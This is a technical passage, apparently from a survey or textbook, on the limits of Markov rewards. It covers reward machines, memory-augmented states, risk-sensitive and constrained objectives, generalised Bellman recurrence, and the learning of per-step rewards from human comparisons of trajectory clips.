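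Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how often random tasks are expressible. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and the standard task had two acceptable policies. They varied six features one at a time, and tested 200 random tasks for each setting:

- the number of states
- the number of actions
- the discount factor
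- the number of acceptable policies
- the randomness of the transitions
- how much the acceptable policies differed from one another

In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The fraction of expressible tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies rose, and fell most noticeably as those policies became more different from one another. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies had to be better than all the others but not equally good. For example, in a problem with two states and two actions, Alice may accept every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. A reward that favours the first action in each state makes the three acceptable policies better than the fourth, but no reward also makes those three equally good.

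These fractions are weak evidence about how many of people's goals rewards can't express. If two policies must be equally good and they differ in more than one state, combining parts of each gives a third policy that is just as good. A reward can therefore make exactly two policies acceptable only if they differ in a single state. For two policies drawn at random from the 81, the chance of that is 8 in 80, or 10%. Most such pairs fail because they are random, and people's goals usually have more structure. The experiment does show that inexpressible tasks aren't limited to specially constructed examples.

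In a second experiment, a Q-learner moved around a four-by-three grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. On 35% of moves it slipped sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which never step towards the fire and rely on slips to get past it. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, the learner quickly learned an acceptable policy from the algorithm's reward. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour, because it makes other policies optimal. Comparing the learning speeds isn't fair, since Alice had to know the right policies before she could construct the reward.

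### One bit of memory

The two-room goal becomes easy to express if we add a bit to the state that records whether the robot has visited the other room, the one it isn't in now. The bit starts at 0. It changes to 1 when the robot first changes rooms, since the robot has then just left the other room, and it never changes back. There are now four states instead of two:

| State | If the robot stays | If the robot changes rooms |
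|---|---|---|
| A, bit 0 | A, bit 0; reward 0 | B, bit 1; reward 1 |
| B, bit 0 | B, bit 0; reward 0 | A, bit 1; reward 1 |
| A, bit 1 | A, bit 1; reward 0 | B, bit 1; reward 0 |
| B, bit 1 | B, bit 1; reward 0 | A, bit 1; reward 0 |

The histories AB and BA now earn 1, and AA and BB earn 0. The reward also works for longer nights. ABAB, for example, earns its only reward at the first change of room. The reward is Markov because it depends only on the current state and the next one. Since this owner doesn't care when the robot sees the second room, γ should be 1. If γ is below 1, the reward must come at the last step, and the state must also include the time.

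This is an example of *state augmentation*, adding facts about the past to the state so that a reward that depends on the past becomes Markov. Planning then takes little computation. For a ten-step night, the robot needs forty values, one for each of four states at each step, instead of a separate decision at each of 699,050 points.

The agent needs to see the bit as well as the reward. In the earlier example with the charger, the best plan had an expected utility of 2.971 and depended on whether the robot had already seen the workshop. If the robot can use only its current room and the time, its best expected utility is 2.962. The loss is small because the missing information matters only if the door jams twice in a row, which happens one time in a hundred.

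### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, generalised this kind of memory. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton, a simple device that is always in one of finitely many states and changes state according to its input. It has

- a finite set U of machine states, one of which is the starting state u₀
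- a rule that gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the events that have just occurred
- a rule that gives the reward for each change of machine state

A separate labelling function determines which events have occurred, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". In the general version, the reward machine outputs a reward function at each step, and this function calculates the reward from the latest state, action and next state.

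In their main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any of the decorations on the floor. The complete machine has four states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | reaches the coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | steps on a decoration | failed | 0 |
| no coffee | anything else | no coffee | 0 |
| has coffee | reaches the office | delivered | 1 |
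| has coffee | steps on a decoration | failed | 0 |
| has coffee | anything else | has coffee | 0 |
| failed or delivered | anything | no change | 0 |

Reaching the office earns 1 if the robot has already fetched the coffee and 0 if it hasn't, so the reward depends on the past. But the reward is Markov if we treat each pair of environment state and machine state as a single state. Any policy earns the same expected return whether we describe the task with the machine or with these pairs, so standard learning algorithms apply.

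A designer who writes the reward machine can also give it to the learner. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use this to learn more from each step. Suppose the robot walks into the office before it has found any coffee. An ordinary Q-learner only finds out that this route earns nothing without coffee. Their method also calculates what the same move would have earned in every other machine state and updates those estimates, so the robot already knows a way to the office when it finds the coffee. With a table of values, the method still converges to an optimal policy if the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

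Their other method splits the task into smaller ones, such as "get coffee" and "go to the office", and learns a policy for each. It can learn faster, but it may settle on a worse overall plan. The reward for each smaller task leaves out the utility of what happens afterward, so a policy trained only to get coffee as quickly as possible will go to the nearest coffee machine, even if a slightly more distant one is much closer to the office.

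### How much memory a goal needs

A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition, such as "coffee, then later the office". Repetition lets them describe loops. For example, a machine with four states can reward a robot each time it completes a patrol of four places in a fixed order.

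Reward machines can't express unlimited counting because they have finitely many states. Suppose the owner wants the robot to spend equally many steps in A and B, on nights of any length. Three more steps in B will even the count if A is three steps ahead, but not if A is four ahead. Each possible lead therefore needs its own machine state, and there are infinitely many possible leads. A single counter would be enough, but Toro Icarte and colleagues leave machines with external memory to future work. Some goals that depend on risk similarly require the state to record all the reward collected so far.

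Even a finite memory can be very large. If the owner wants the robot to visit every room, in any order, the state must record the set of rooms visited and the current room. With n rooms there are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, which is 5,120 for ten rooms and more than ten million for twenty. If the owner wants the second half of a forty-step night to repeat the first half, the robot must remember which of 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences of rooms it followed in the first half. Using the whole history as the state always works, but the number of histories grows exponentially with time.

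So the question is how much of the past we can safely forget. Haskell answers this for a person who chooses how much to consume in each of finitely many periods, and whose preferences may depend on everything that has happened. Two histories can share one memory state if they meet three conditions:

- The physical state is the same at the end of both.
- The person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows.
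- The histories still meet these conditions after any further step that is the same for both.

Without the last condition, we might merge two histories that look alike now and then be unable to update the merged state correctly.

We can apply the same test to the two-room robot if we count only the reward it can still earn. The histories ABA and BBA can share a state because both end in A and the robot can't earn anything more after either one. AAA needs a different state because the robot would still earn 1 by visiting B later. This leaves the same four states as in the table above, however long the night is.

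Haskell proves that, under a set of axioms and continuity conditions, the memory built in this way is the smallest that allows utility to be calculated recursively. The recursion resembles the Bellman equation, but it need not add present and future utility, and the person's attitude to risk may depend on the memory. If the available choices depend on the past only through the merged state, a policy based on that state is as good as any policy that uses the full history.

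This result identifies the right memory but doesn't guarantee that it is small. One number may be enough for preferences that depend on habits or wealth, but for arbitrary preferences there may be no two histories that can be merged. The theory also requires people to compare lives with different pasts, such as the same plan after a traumatic history and after a happy one. Most people would find that harder than choosing between two plans from where they are now.

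### Does memory rescue the reward hypothesis?

Bowling and colleagues mention later work by Abel and others that resolves the entailment example with a simple procedure for constructing states. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore say that a suitable reward existed all along, and that the 2021 theorem only shows what happens when a designer fixes the states before considering the goal. Sutton doesn't specify what the state must contain in his statement of the hypothesis.

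Abel and colleagues deliberately take the states as given. They say that allowing rewards to depend on history raises the question of whether the state space must change too. They also doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because there are so many histories.

Adding memory does move part of the goal from the reward into the state. The extra bit doesn't improve any prediction, so the only reason to include it is that the owner cares about it. A reward of "1 when the bit changes" means nothing until someone specifies what the bit records. If the state may contain the entire history, the hypothesis is trivially true, just as it is when rewards may depend on the whole past.

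It is more informative to claim that a particular goal has a Markov reward once a small memory is added to the state. This is true for seeing both rooms and for delivering coffee, but not for repeating the first half of a long night, even though that goal takes only one sentence to describe.

### Learning what to remember

Reward machines need a designer who can write down the relevant events, and Haskell's construction starts from known preferences. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent learn its own memory. Both the next observation and the reward can depend on the entire history. After each observation, the agent updates its memory using only the old memory, its last action and the new observation, then chooses an action using only the updated memory.

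The algorithm treats a memory update much like an action. Let sₜ be the memory, aₜ the action and oₜ the observation at step t, and let π be the probability that the agent stores sₜ and then takes aₜ. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters in the direction

Σₜ (rewards from step t onward) · ∇ log π(sₜ, aₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where ∇ log π is the direction that makes the stored memory and chosen action more likely. Memories and actions that came before high rewards become more likely. Kar and colleagues prove that, averaged over many episodes, this direction is the one that increases the expected total reward fastest, even though each term uses only the previous memory and not the full history.

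Many earlier methods train the memory to predict future observations. For a goal like the two-room one, this could remove the information the agent needs, because knowing whether the agent has seen the other room doesn't help predict the door. Training the memory for reward instead favors keeping this bit.

Kar and colleagues compared their algorithm with two versions of an earlier method whose memory is meant to predict both rewards and future observations. They used five tasks: two mazes, a medical treatment problem, a machine that wears out, and a cart that must balance a pole. They trained each method for a million steps, with ten random seeds and memories of comparable size. Their algorithm had the highest median score in all five tasks when they compared the best version from each training run.

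Agents need memory in these tasks mainly because information is hidden, not because the goal depends on the past. In one maze, for example, 11 locations produce only 7 different observations, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal. An agent that knew its location would need no memory. The results are therefore evidence that the algorithm can learn a memory from reward, but they don't show how well it would learn to remember something that matters only for the goal.

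The convergence theorem guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the best memory and policy. The estimates can also vary a lot from episode to episode, and the learning curves for the mazes fluctuate noticeably. If the goal depends on the past, whoever calculates the agent's rewards must keep track of the past, even if the agent learns its own memory.

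## Goals that depend on risk or on constraints

A small memory was enough for the owner who wants both rooms checked, because that owner can judge each night on its own. Some goals that involve risk can also be judged this way. An owner who wants the night's return to reach a target has a utility function over histories, because one night's history is enough to tell whether the return reached it. An owner who wants returns to vary little from night to night might also be called cautious, but has no such utility function, because that variation can't be judged from a single night.

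Let G(h) be the return of a history h. The first owner has the utility function u(h) = f(G(h)), where f is curved, and maximises its expected value. Each history still has a utility, and all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold, but the utility is not a sum of rewards.

The second owner might maximise the mean of G minus λ times the variance of G (the average squared distance from the mean). A single history has no variance, so this score depends on the probability distribution over all possible histories. No utility function over histories has this score as its expected value. For example, a guaranteed return of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed return of 2 scores 2. If the score were an expected utility, an even chance of each would score 1, but it scores 1 − λ.

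### A target of ten

Suppose the goal is a total of at least 10, and the last choice is between a sure 2 and a coin toss for 6 or nothing:

| Total so far | Probability of success with the sure 2 | Probability of success with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | ½ |
| 4 | 0 | ½ |

The sure 2 is the better choice when the running total is 8, but the coin toss is better when it is 4. The ranking of the same two continuations depends on the past, so these preferences violate memorylessness, and a reward that ignores the running total can't produce both choices.

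Applying f to each reward separately doesn't help, because no single reward here reaches 10 and every step would be worth 0. Koenig, Muise and Sanner point out in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that the two calculations generally give different results. They also note that deadlines have the same all-or-nothing form as this target. A lunar rover that must reach a site within its energy limit has a utility of 1 if it stays within the limit and 0 otherwise.

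### Carrying the running total

The repair is to put the total in the state. Bäuerle and Ott did this in 2011 for one measure of risk, and Ávila Pires and colleagues generalise it in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They add a number c, the *stock*, and update it after each reward r:

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Without discounting, an agent with a target of 10 can start with a stock of −10. Its stock is −2 after it has collected 8 and −6 after it has collected 4, and it succeeds if it finishes at 0 or above.

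The division by γ allows for the lower weight of later rewards. If γ is ½ and the first reward is 4, the stock becomes (−10 + 4)/½ = −12, because the agent now needs 12 from a step that counts half as much. In general, if Gₜ is the return from step t onward,

c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ·(cₜ + Gₜ).

The agent can therefore treat its current stock and future return as if the interaction had just begun. This works if multiplying every total by γ doesn't change how f ranks lotteries. A threshold at 0 meets this condition but a threshold at 10 doesn't, so the 10 goes into the starting stock instead of into f.

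One agent can then pursue many targets. Suppose each apple adds 1 to the agent's stock, and the agent's goal is to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible. It will collect three apples if its stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single network that could reach various requested scores in the video game Pong.

When the state includes the stock c, an ordinary reward can express the goal. Without discounting, that reward is the increment in utility, f(c′) − f(c). Such increments usually depend on the whole past, but here they depend on it only through the stock. For the target of 10, the agent gets 1 when the stock reaches 10 and, if it can also lose points, −1 when the stock drops back below 10.

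Including the total reward so far makes the state larger. If every reward is a whole number from 0 to 6, there are at most 6n + 1 possible totals after n steps, which is manageable. If rewards can be any amount, the number of possible totals may grow exponentially with n. Koenig and colleagues describe methods that store a piecewise linear function of the total for each state. These methods can give upper and lower bounds on the true value, which show how large the error could be.

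For a fixed number of undiscounted steps, planning with the stock can optimise any expected utility of the return. It can fail when the interaction has no last step. Suppose an agent can wait for nothing or take a reward of 1 and stop, and its goal is a discounted total above 0. Waiting one more step doesn't prevent it from reaching the goal, as long as it takes the reward eventually. A planner that compares actions one step at a time therefore finds a tie at every step, and if it always breaks ties by waiting, it never gets the reward. For this reason, the guarantee that Ávila Pires and colleagues prove for endless discounted problems assumes that f has a limited slope, which rules out jumps.

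### Why exponential utility needs no total

Some curved functions don't need the stock. Let u(h) = 1 − e^(−λG(h)) with λ > 0, which is averse to risk because each extra unit of return adds less than the one before. Without discounting, G(x·h) = r(x) + G(h), so

u(x·h) = 1 − e^(−λr(x))·e^(−λG(h))

= [1 − e^(−λr(x))] + e^(−λr(x))·u(h).

This is the affine decomposition, with a reward of 1 − e^(−λr(x)) and a multiplier of e^(−λr(x)). The multiplier is always positive, so the preferences are memoryless. (A negative reward gives a multiplier above 1, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem allows and the Markov Reward Theorem doesn't.)

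If e^(−λ) is ½, the sure 2 has utility 1 − ¼ = 0.75 and the coin toss has expected utility ½·(1 − 1/64) ≈ 0.49. If the agent already has 8, the difference is 256 times smaller but has the same sign. This agent takes the sure 2 whatever its total, although the coin toss yields 3 on average.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that there are essentially no other exceptions. It considers continuous measures of the undiscounted return that a planner can always optimise exactly by working backwards without adding to the state. Such a measure must satisfy independence, and adding the same amount to every return must not change its rankings. Independence and continuity together imply that the measure ranks returns by the expected value of a utility function f. Since adding a constant c to every return doesn't change the rankings, f(c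 + x) must be a rescaled and shifted copy of f(x) for every c, as in the proof of the affine decomposition. Only linear and exponential functions have this property.

Their result covers even planners that keep the full probability distribution of the future return from each state, so these planners still need a record of the past.

The exceptions also don't fully describe what people want. Koenig and colleagues note that an exponential function can't represent a deadline, or the fact that people typically become less averse to risk as they become wealthier.

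The exception no longer holds when rewards are discounted. After t steps, the remaining return counts only γᵗ as much, so the agent acts as if λγᵗ had replaced λ. With γ = ½ and e^(−λ) = ½, it takes the sure 2 if the choice comes at the first or second step, and tosses the coin if it comes later. The state must therefore include the time.

### Variance penalties

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the variance penalty with two rewards. Chance sets the first to 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses the second, again 0 or 1. With even odds and a penalty of 3 times the variance, the scores are:

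| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| the opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The best policy has to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the example violates their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and that adding information to the state solves the problem.

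The fifth axiom fails. Take a step x with a reward of 1. Applying the axiom to two lotteries with equal means and different variances shows that γ(x) must be 1. The axiom then requires indifference between a 50/50 lottery over x·A and B and a 50/50 lottery over x·B and A. If A is a sure 2 and B is a sure 0, the first lottery gives 3 or 0 and the second gives 1 or 2. The means are equal, but the second has a much smaller variance.

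But independence also fails, and adding memory can't fix that. A sure total of 2 scores higher than a sure total of 1. Mixing each, at even odds, with a sure total of 1 changes the scores to 0.75 and 1, which reverses the order.

A reward for choosing the opposite of the first reward would produce the right policy in this environment, but it doesn't represent the preference. If the first reward is instead 1 with probability 0.9, always choosing 1 scores 1.9 − 3·0.09 = 1.63, while choosing the opposite still scores 1. An agent that has just received a 1 should therefore choose 1 again, although with the same history it should choose 0 in the original environment. A reward can't produce the right choice in both environments unless its designer already knows the odds.

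There is a way to find the best policy when the odds are known. The variance is the smallest value that the average of (G − b)² can take for any number b, so the score equals

max_b E[G − 3·(G − b)²].

For a fixed b, this is the expected value of a curved function of the return, and an agent with a stock can maximise it. The planner can try many values of b and keep the best result. In the example, the best b is 1 when the odds are even and 1.9 when they are nine to one.

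Ávila Pires and colleagues do the same for *conditional value at risk*, the average return in the worst fraction τ of cases. This measure also violates independence, but it equals the maximum over thresholds b of b minus 1/τ times the expected amount by which the return falls short of b. They search a grid of thresholds and prove that a fine enough grid gives a nearly optimal policy.

### Constraints on an average

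Designers often want to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a taxi makes two trips and takes the left or the right road each time. The left road brings in an extra 2 in fares on the first trip and 4 on the second, but uses one unit of energy more than budgeted. The right road brings in nothing extra and saves one unit:

| History | Extra fares | Energy saved |
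|---|---|---|
| LL | 6 | −2 |
| LR | 2 | 0 |
| RL | 4 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 2 |

Both columns are ordinary sums of per-step rewards. The goal is to earn as much as possible on average while keeping the average energy saved at or above 0, and any plan that meets this limit is better than any plan that breaks it.

This goal violates independence, because mixing two options with the same third option can reverse their ranking. RL is better than LL, because LL breaks the limit. But when each is mixed with an even chance of RR, the mixture with RL earns 2 and saves 1 on average, and the mixture with LL earns 3 and saves 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with LL is better because it earns more.

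It also violates continuity. RL is better than LR, and LR is better than LL, so continuity requires some mixture of RL and LL to be exactly as good as LR. But any chance of LL, however small, breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than LR, while RL alone is better than LR.

Bowling and colleagues make both points using four histories with the same names. No single table of payoffs fits their lotteries, because RR has to meet the limit in their argument about independence but break it in their argument about continuity. The payoffs above avoid this conflict, so their conclusion stands.

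Constraints can also make randomness necessary. If the taxi must save at least 1 unit on average, its best plan is to choose between RL and RR by tossing a coin, which earns 2. A mixture never has a higher expected utility than both of its parts, so no reward makes the coin toss the only best plan.

A limit that applies to each day is different because we can check it against one history. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest minimising the expected size of the violation, which is an expected utility of the return. If some policy always stays within the limit, the minimum is 0 and the planner finds such a policy. They also consider an owner who scores a policy 1 if it is certain to stay within the limit and 0 otherwise. This scoring rule violates independence, so no reward can express it. However, a planner that keeps the stock and the full distribution of returns can optimise it over a fixed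 number of undiscounted steps.

### Are these goals irrational?

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that a goal that violates the axioms isn't coherent. Bowling and colleagues take roughly this position, since their theorem covers only goals that someone can express rationally.

The variance penalty is a good example for someone defending per-state rewards. After receiving a reward of 1, the agent turns down another 1, although no uncertainty remains and it prefers a total of 2 to a total of 1. It refuses because of an outcome that could have happened but didn't. Conditional value at risk is easier to defend as a goal, because extra reward in one outcome never lowers it.

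Exponential utility is another way to get roughly a variance penalty. When λ is small, an agent with this utility values a gamble about as much as a sure return equal to the gamble's mean minus λ/2 times its variance. The agent never throws reward away, and without discounting it doesn't need a stock.

The defence is weaker against constraints. A company with ten thousand taxis that limits average energy use is in effect limiting the total energy the fleet actually uses. If we treat the whole fleet's day as the history, "as many fares as possible, with a very large penalty for exceeding the total" is an ordinary expected utility. The violation appears only when we evaluate one taxi by itself. The violation is harder to justify for a company with a single taxi and a single day. If a coin toss sends that taxi along LL, it exceeds the budget for certain, and the company's only justification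 is that the taxi might have gone along RR.

Designers also use limits because they can't name an exchange rate between fares and energy. That seems reasonable, though their preferences may be incomplete rather than precisely in favor of the limit. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) groups such multi-objective tasks and risk-sensitive tasks with modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

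### Three conditions for a Bellman equation

Whether a goal is rational is a separate question from whether an agent can plan for it step by step. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) give three conditions for step-by-step planning in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*.

The condition on *dynamics* is that the agent can summarize the past in a form that serves as a state and update that summary at each step. With ordinary probabilities, the whole history is always such a summary.

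The *return* must combine one contribution per step, using an operation ⊕ such as addition. Each contribution may depend on the past, but only through another summary that the agent can update.

The condition on *aggregation* concerns F, the rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number, such as the expected value. It has two parts. Applying F in stages, first to what follows each possible next step and then across those steps, must give the same number as applying it once. And a contribution r that is already known must come out of the calculation:

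F[r ⊕ G] = r ⊙ F[G],

where ⊙ is some operation that combines r with a value.

If all three conditions hold, we can put the two summaries together as z and write

V(z) = F[r ⊙ V(z′)],

where z′ is the summary after the next step. With expectation and addition, this is the usual Bellman equation. To get an equation for the best policy, Rosas and colleagues also require that a best policy exists and that improving what follows never lowers the result. The variance penalty fails this last requirement, since raising the total from 1 to 2 in half the cases lowers the score from 1 to 0.75.

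The conditions help to identify the right repair. Suppose F gives the sure amount that is as good as a gamble for someone whose utility is the square root of money. An even chance of 0 or 4 is as good as a sure 1, because (½·√0 + ½·√4)² = 1. If the person already has 5, the possible totals are 5 and 9, which are as good as a sure 6.85 rather than 5 + 1 = 6. Rosas and colleagues note that, among rules of this kind, the amount already in hand can be added separately only for exponential utility, with the plain expected value as the limiting case. The repair is to move the square root from F into the return and make F an ordinary expected value. The state must then include the total so far for the return condition to hold again.

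Conditional value at risk fails for a different reason. Suppose a first coin toss leads left or right, and a second gives 0 or 4 on the left and 2 or 6 on the right. The worst half of the four outcomes is 0 and 2, which average 1. If we instead take the worst half at each toss, we get 0 on the left and 2 on the right, and then 0 overall. We can replace F with an ordinary expected value by putting all the probability on the two worst outcomes, but we need to know the returns and the policy to tell which outcomes those are.

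### Replacing the sum

The return condition allows operations other than addition. Tang and colleagues keep the reward and the state as they are and change only how the rewards combine. To maximise the best single reward, for example, the recursion is

u(x·h) = max(r(x), γ·u(h)).

Other measures must be computed from several numbers. The mean reward requires the sum of the rewards and the number of steps, and the variance of the rewards also requires the sum of their squares. This variance measures how much rewards fluctuate within one history, so it is a function of that history, unlike the variance of returns across histories. Penalising it can still produce unwanted behaviour. In a simulated Moon landing, a lander that maximised the discounted sum of rewards minus this variance stayed in the air, because the unusually large reward for landing or penalty for crashing would have increased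 the variance.

Tang and colleagues also trained an agent to choose investments by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. The agent achieved an average ratio of 1.12 over five runs, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. These ratios had standard deviations of about 0.8 to 1.2, so the results are weak evidence that the new method is better.

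Even if a plan can be evaluated recursively, working backwards may not find the best plan. For example, when the goal is to maximize mean reward, a single reward of 4 is better than three rewards of 3. But if a reward of 0 comes first, the overall means are 2 and 2.25, so the three rewards are better.

The maximum without discounting avoids this problem when everything is certain, because a higher maximum later never lowers the overall maximum, but the problem returns when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a coin toss for 6 or nothing. If its best reward so far is 0, it prefers the sure reward, which gives an expected maximum of 4, compared with 3 for the coin toss. If its best reward so far is 3, it prefers the coin toss, which gives 4.5, compared with 4 for the sure reward. In the terms of Rosas and colleagues, the known reward can't be moved outside the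 expected value.

According to Tang and colleagues, an early method for this goal swapped the order of the expected value and the maximum, so it optimised the largest expected reward instead of the expected largest reward. Later researchers corrected this by adding information to the state. For the undiscounted maximum, adding the best reward so far is enough.

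## Inferring per-step rewards from judgments of whole histories

So far we have started from known utilities and asked whether rewards can reproduce them. In practice, a robot's owner may not know what number to give a step in the workshop, but can watch recordings of two nights and say which went better. Reward learning uses such judgments to look for per-step rewards whose totals tend to be higher for the histories people prefer.

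### From comparisons to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this approach into deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Let R(h) be the undiscounted sum of the rewards along h. They assume that a person who compares h with h′ chooses h with probability

P(h over h′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[R(h) − R(h′)])).

When two histories have equal totals, the person is equally likely to pick either. When the totals differ by 2, the person picks the history with the higher total 88% of the time. Chess federations use a similar formula to convert a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. The learner adjusts the rewards to minimise the sum of −ln P over the answers people gave, where P is the predicted probability of each answer. An answer with a predicted probability of 88% adds 0.13 to this loss, and the opposite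 answer would add 2.13.

Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. One network learned the rewards from their answers, while another learned to choose actions that earn high rewards. About an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

The formula uses people's inconsistency to determine the size of rewards. Solving it for the totals gives R(h) − R(h′) = ln[P/(1 − P)], so how often someone picks h determines the difference in total reward, just as break-even gambles determine the relative sizes of utility differences in the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that perfectly consistent answers can leave out this information. Suppose an agent can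 take 0 for certain or accept an even chance of winning w or losing 10. A person who compares the three outcomes ranks the win first and the loss last whether w is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if w is 11. A learner that sees only comparisons of outcomes therefore relies heavily on the logistic formula being right about how people err.

Comparisons of equally long clips also don't determine the level of the rewards, since adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally. Christiano and colleagues normalize the learned rewards to have a mean of zero. This is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts.

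### What people judge when they compare clips

A short clip usually ends before it shows the consequences of the agent's actions. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit, and another of a car that scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first has the higher sum of rewards because only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

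Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge *regret*, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available:

regret(h) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

V*(s) is the highest expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest if the agent takes action a first. Lower regret is better. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose instead that people add their own estimate V of the reward that will follow the clip's final state, which may be wrong, to the clip's summed reward.

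One pair of one-step clips distinguishes all three accounts. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with six steps left and earns 1 for each step in the workshop. The door is now more dangerous, and one time in ten it traps the robot for the rest of the night. In one clip the robot tries the door and gets trapped, and in the other it stays in the kitchen. The expected total reward was 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for trying the door and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for staying, if the robot tries the door at the next step.

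| What the person judges | Tries the door, gets trapped | Stays | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| summed reward | 0 | 0 | neither |
| regret | 0 | 0.9 | tries the door |
| summed reward plus value of final state | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3.6 = 3.6 | stays |

Someone who judges by regret approves of the right decision despite its bad luck, while someone who looks at the final state prefers the robot that is still free. When transitions are deterministic, summing V*(s) − Q*(s, a) along a clip cancels the intermediate values and leaves V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)]. The two people then rank clips from the same start identically, as long as they estimate the values correctly.

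Marklund and Van Roy's main objection to regret is that it can lead to the wrong reward when the person judging has false beliefs. Suppose a treasure lies on the right of a grid, and a person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. This person approves of moves to the left. A learner that is given the true layout, and built on the assumption that the person knows it too, infers a reward on the left. If the learner instead fits V along with the rewards, V can account for the mistaken belief. They prove that such a learner recovers the right goal from enough comparisons if the goal has a Markov reward and the person's imagined future meets certain conditions. In a simulation, two artificial judges had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls of a five-by-five grid. The learner recovered the shared reward from either judge's comparisons, with a typical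 error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. It learned faster when the clips being compared ended in the same state, because V then cancels.

### Tests with people

Knox and colleagues tested summed reward against regret on a delivery game. A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid, and each move costs 1 or 2, depending on the road. The van gains 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. The researchers taught participants these amounts in dollars, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

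The average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the answers people actually gave, so regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to choose the clip whose final state was better relative to its start. The game involves no chance, so we can't use the result to distinguish regret from Marklund and Van Roy's account.

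The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed 39 people each clip's summed reward and 43 people its regret, without telling anyone to use the numbers. Compared with 42 people who saw no numbers, each group's answers shifted significantly towards the quantity they saw. Changing only the question's wording had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers towards summed reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

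A further experiment added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that regret and the final-state account make different predictions. Ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a question meant to draw attention to where the van ends up. The only significant shift was towards regret. This was the only one of these experiments that could distinguish the two accounts, but ten people per group is too few to settle which is right.

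A more basic limit is that the experimenters taught participants a per-step reward and asked them to judge with it in mind. The results therefore show how people use an additive goal they have been given, and all three accounts assume such a goal. None of the accounts would fit the owner who wants both rooms checked unless the state were enlarged.

People's expectations about the agent matter too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the best possible future in the regret formula with the future the person expects from this particular agent. For example, a fast route along a cliff is a good choice for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. In the paper's experiment, one group watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the rules, another watched a video of it drifting and crashing, and a third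 saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, with one drive in each pair faster and the other more careful. Of 259 recruits, the analysis kept 46 per group, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crashes chose careful driving more often than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

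Dandekar and colleagues used a simulated grid with cliffs to test how wrong expectations about an agent's control affect its average return. When the agent made no random moves, labels that assumed flawless control led to an average return of 7.92, and labels that assumed 50% random moves led to 3.47. When half of its moves were random, the labels that assumed flawless control did worse, with −8.45 against −7.36. The matching assumption wasn't always best, though, because assuming flawless control still worked better for an agent with 10% random moves.

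### Treating means as ends

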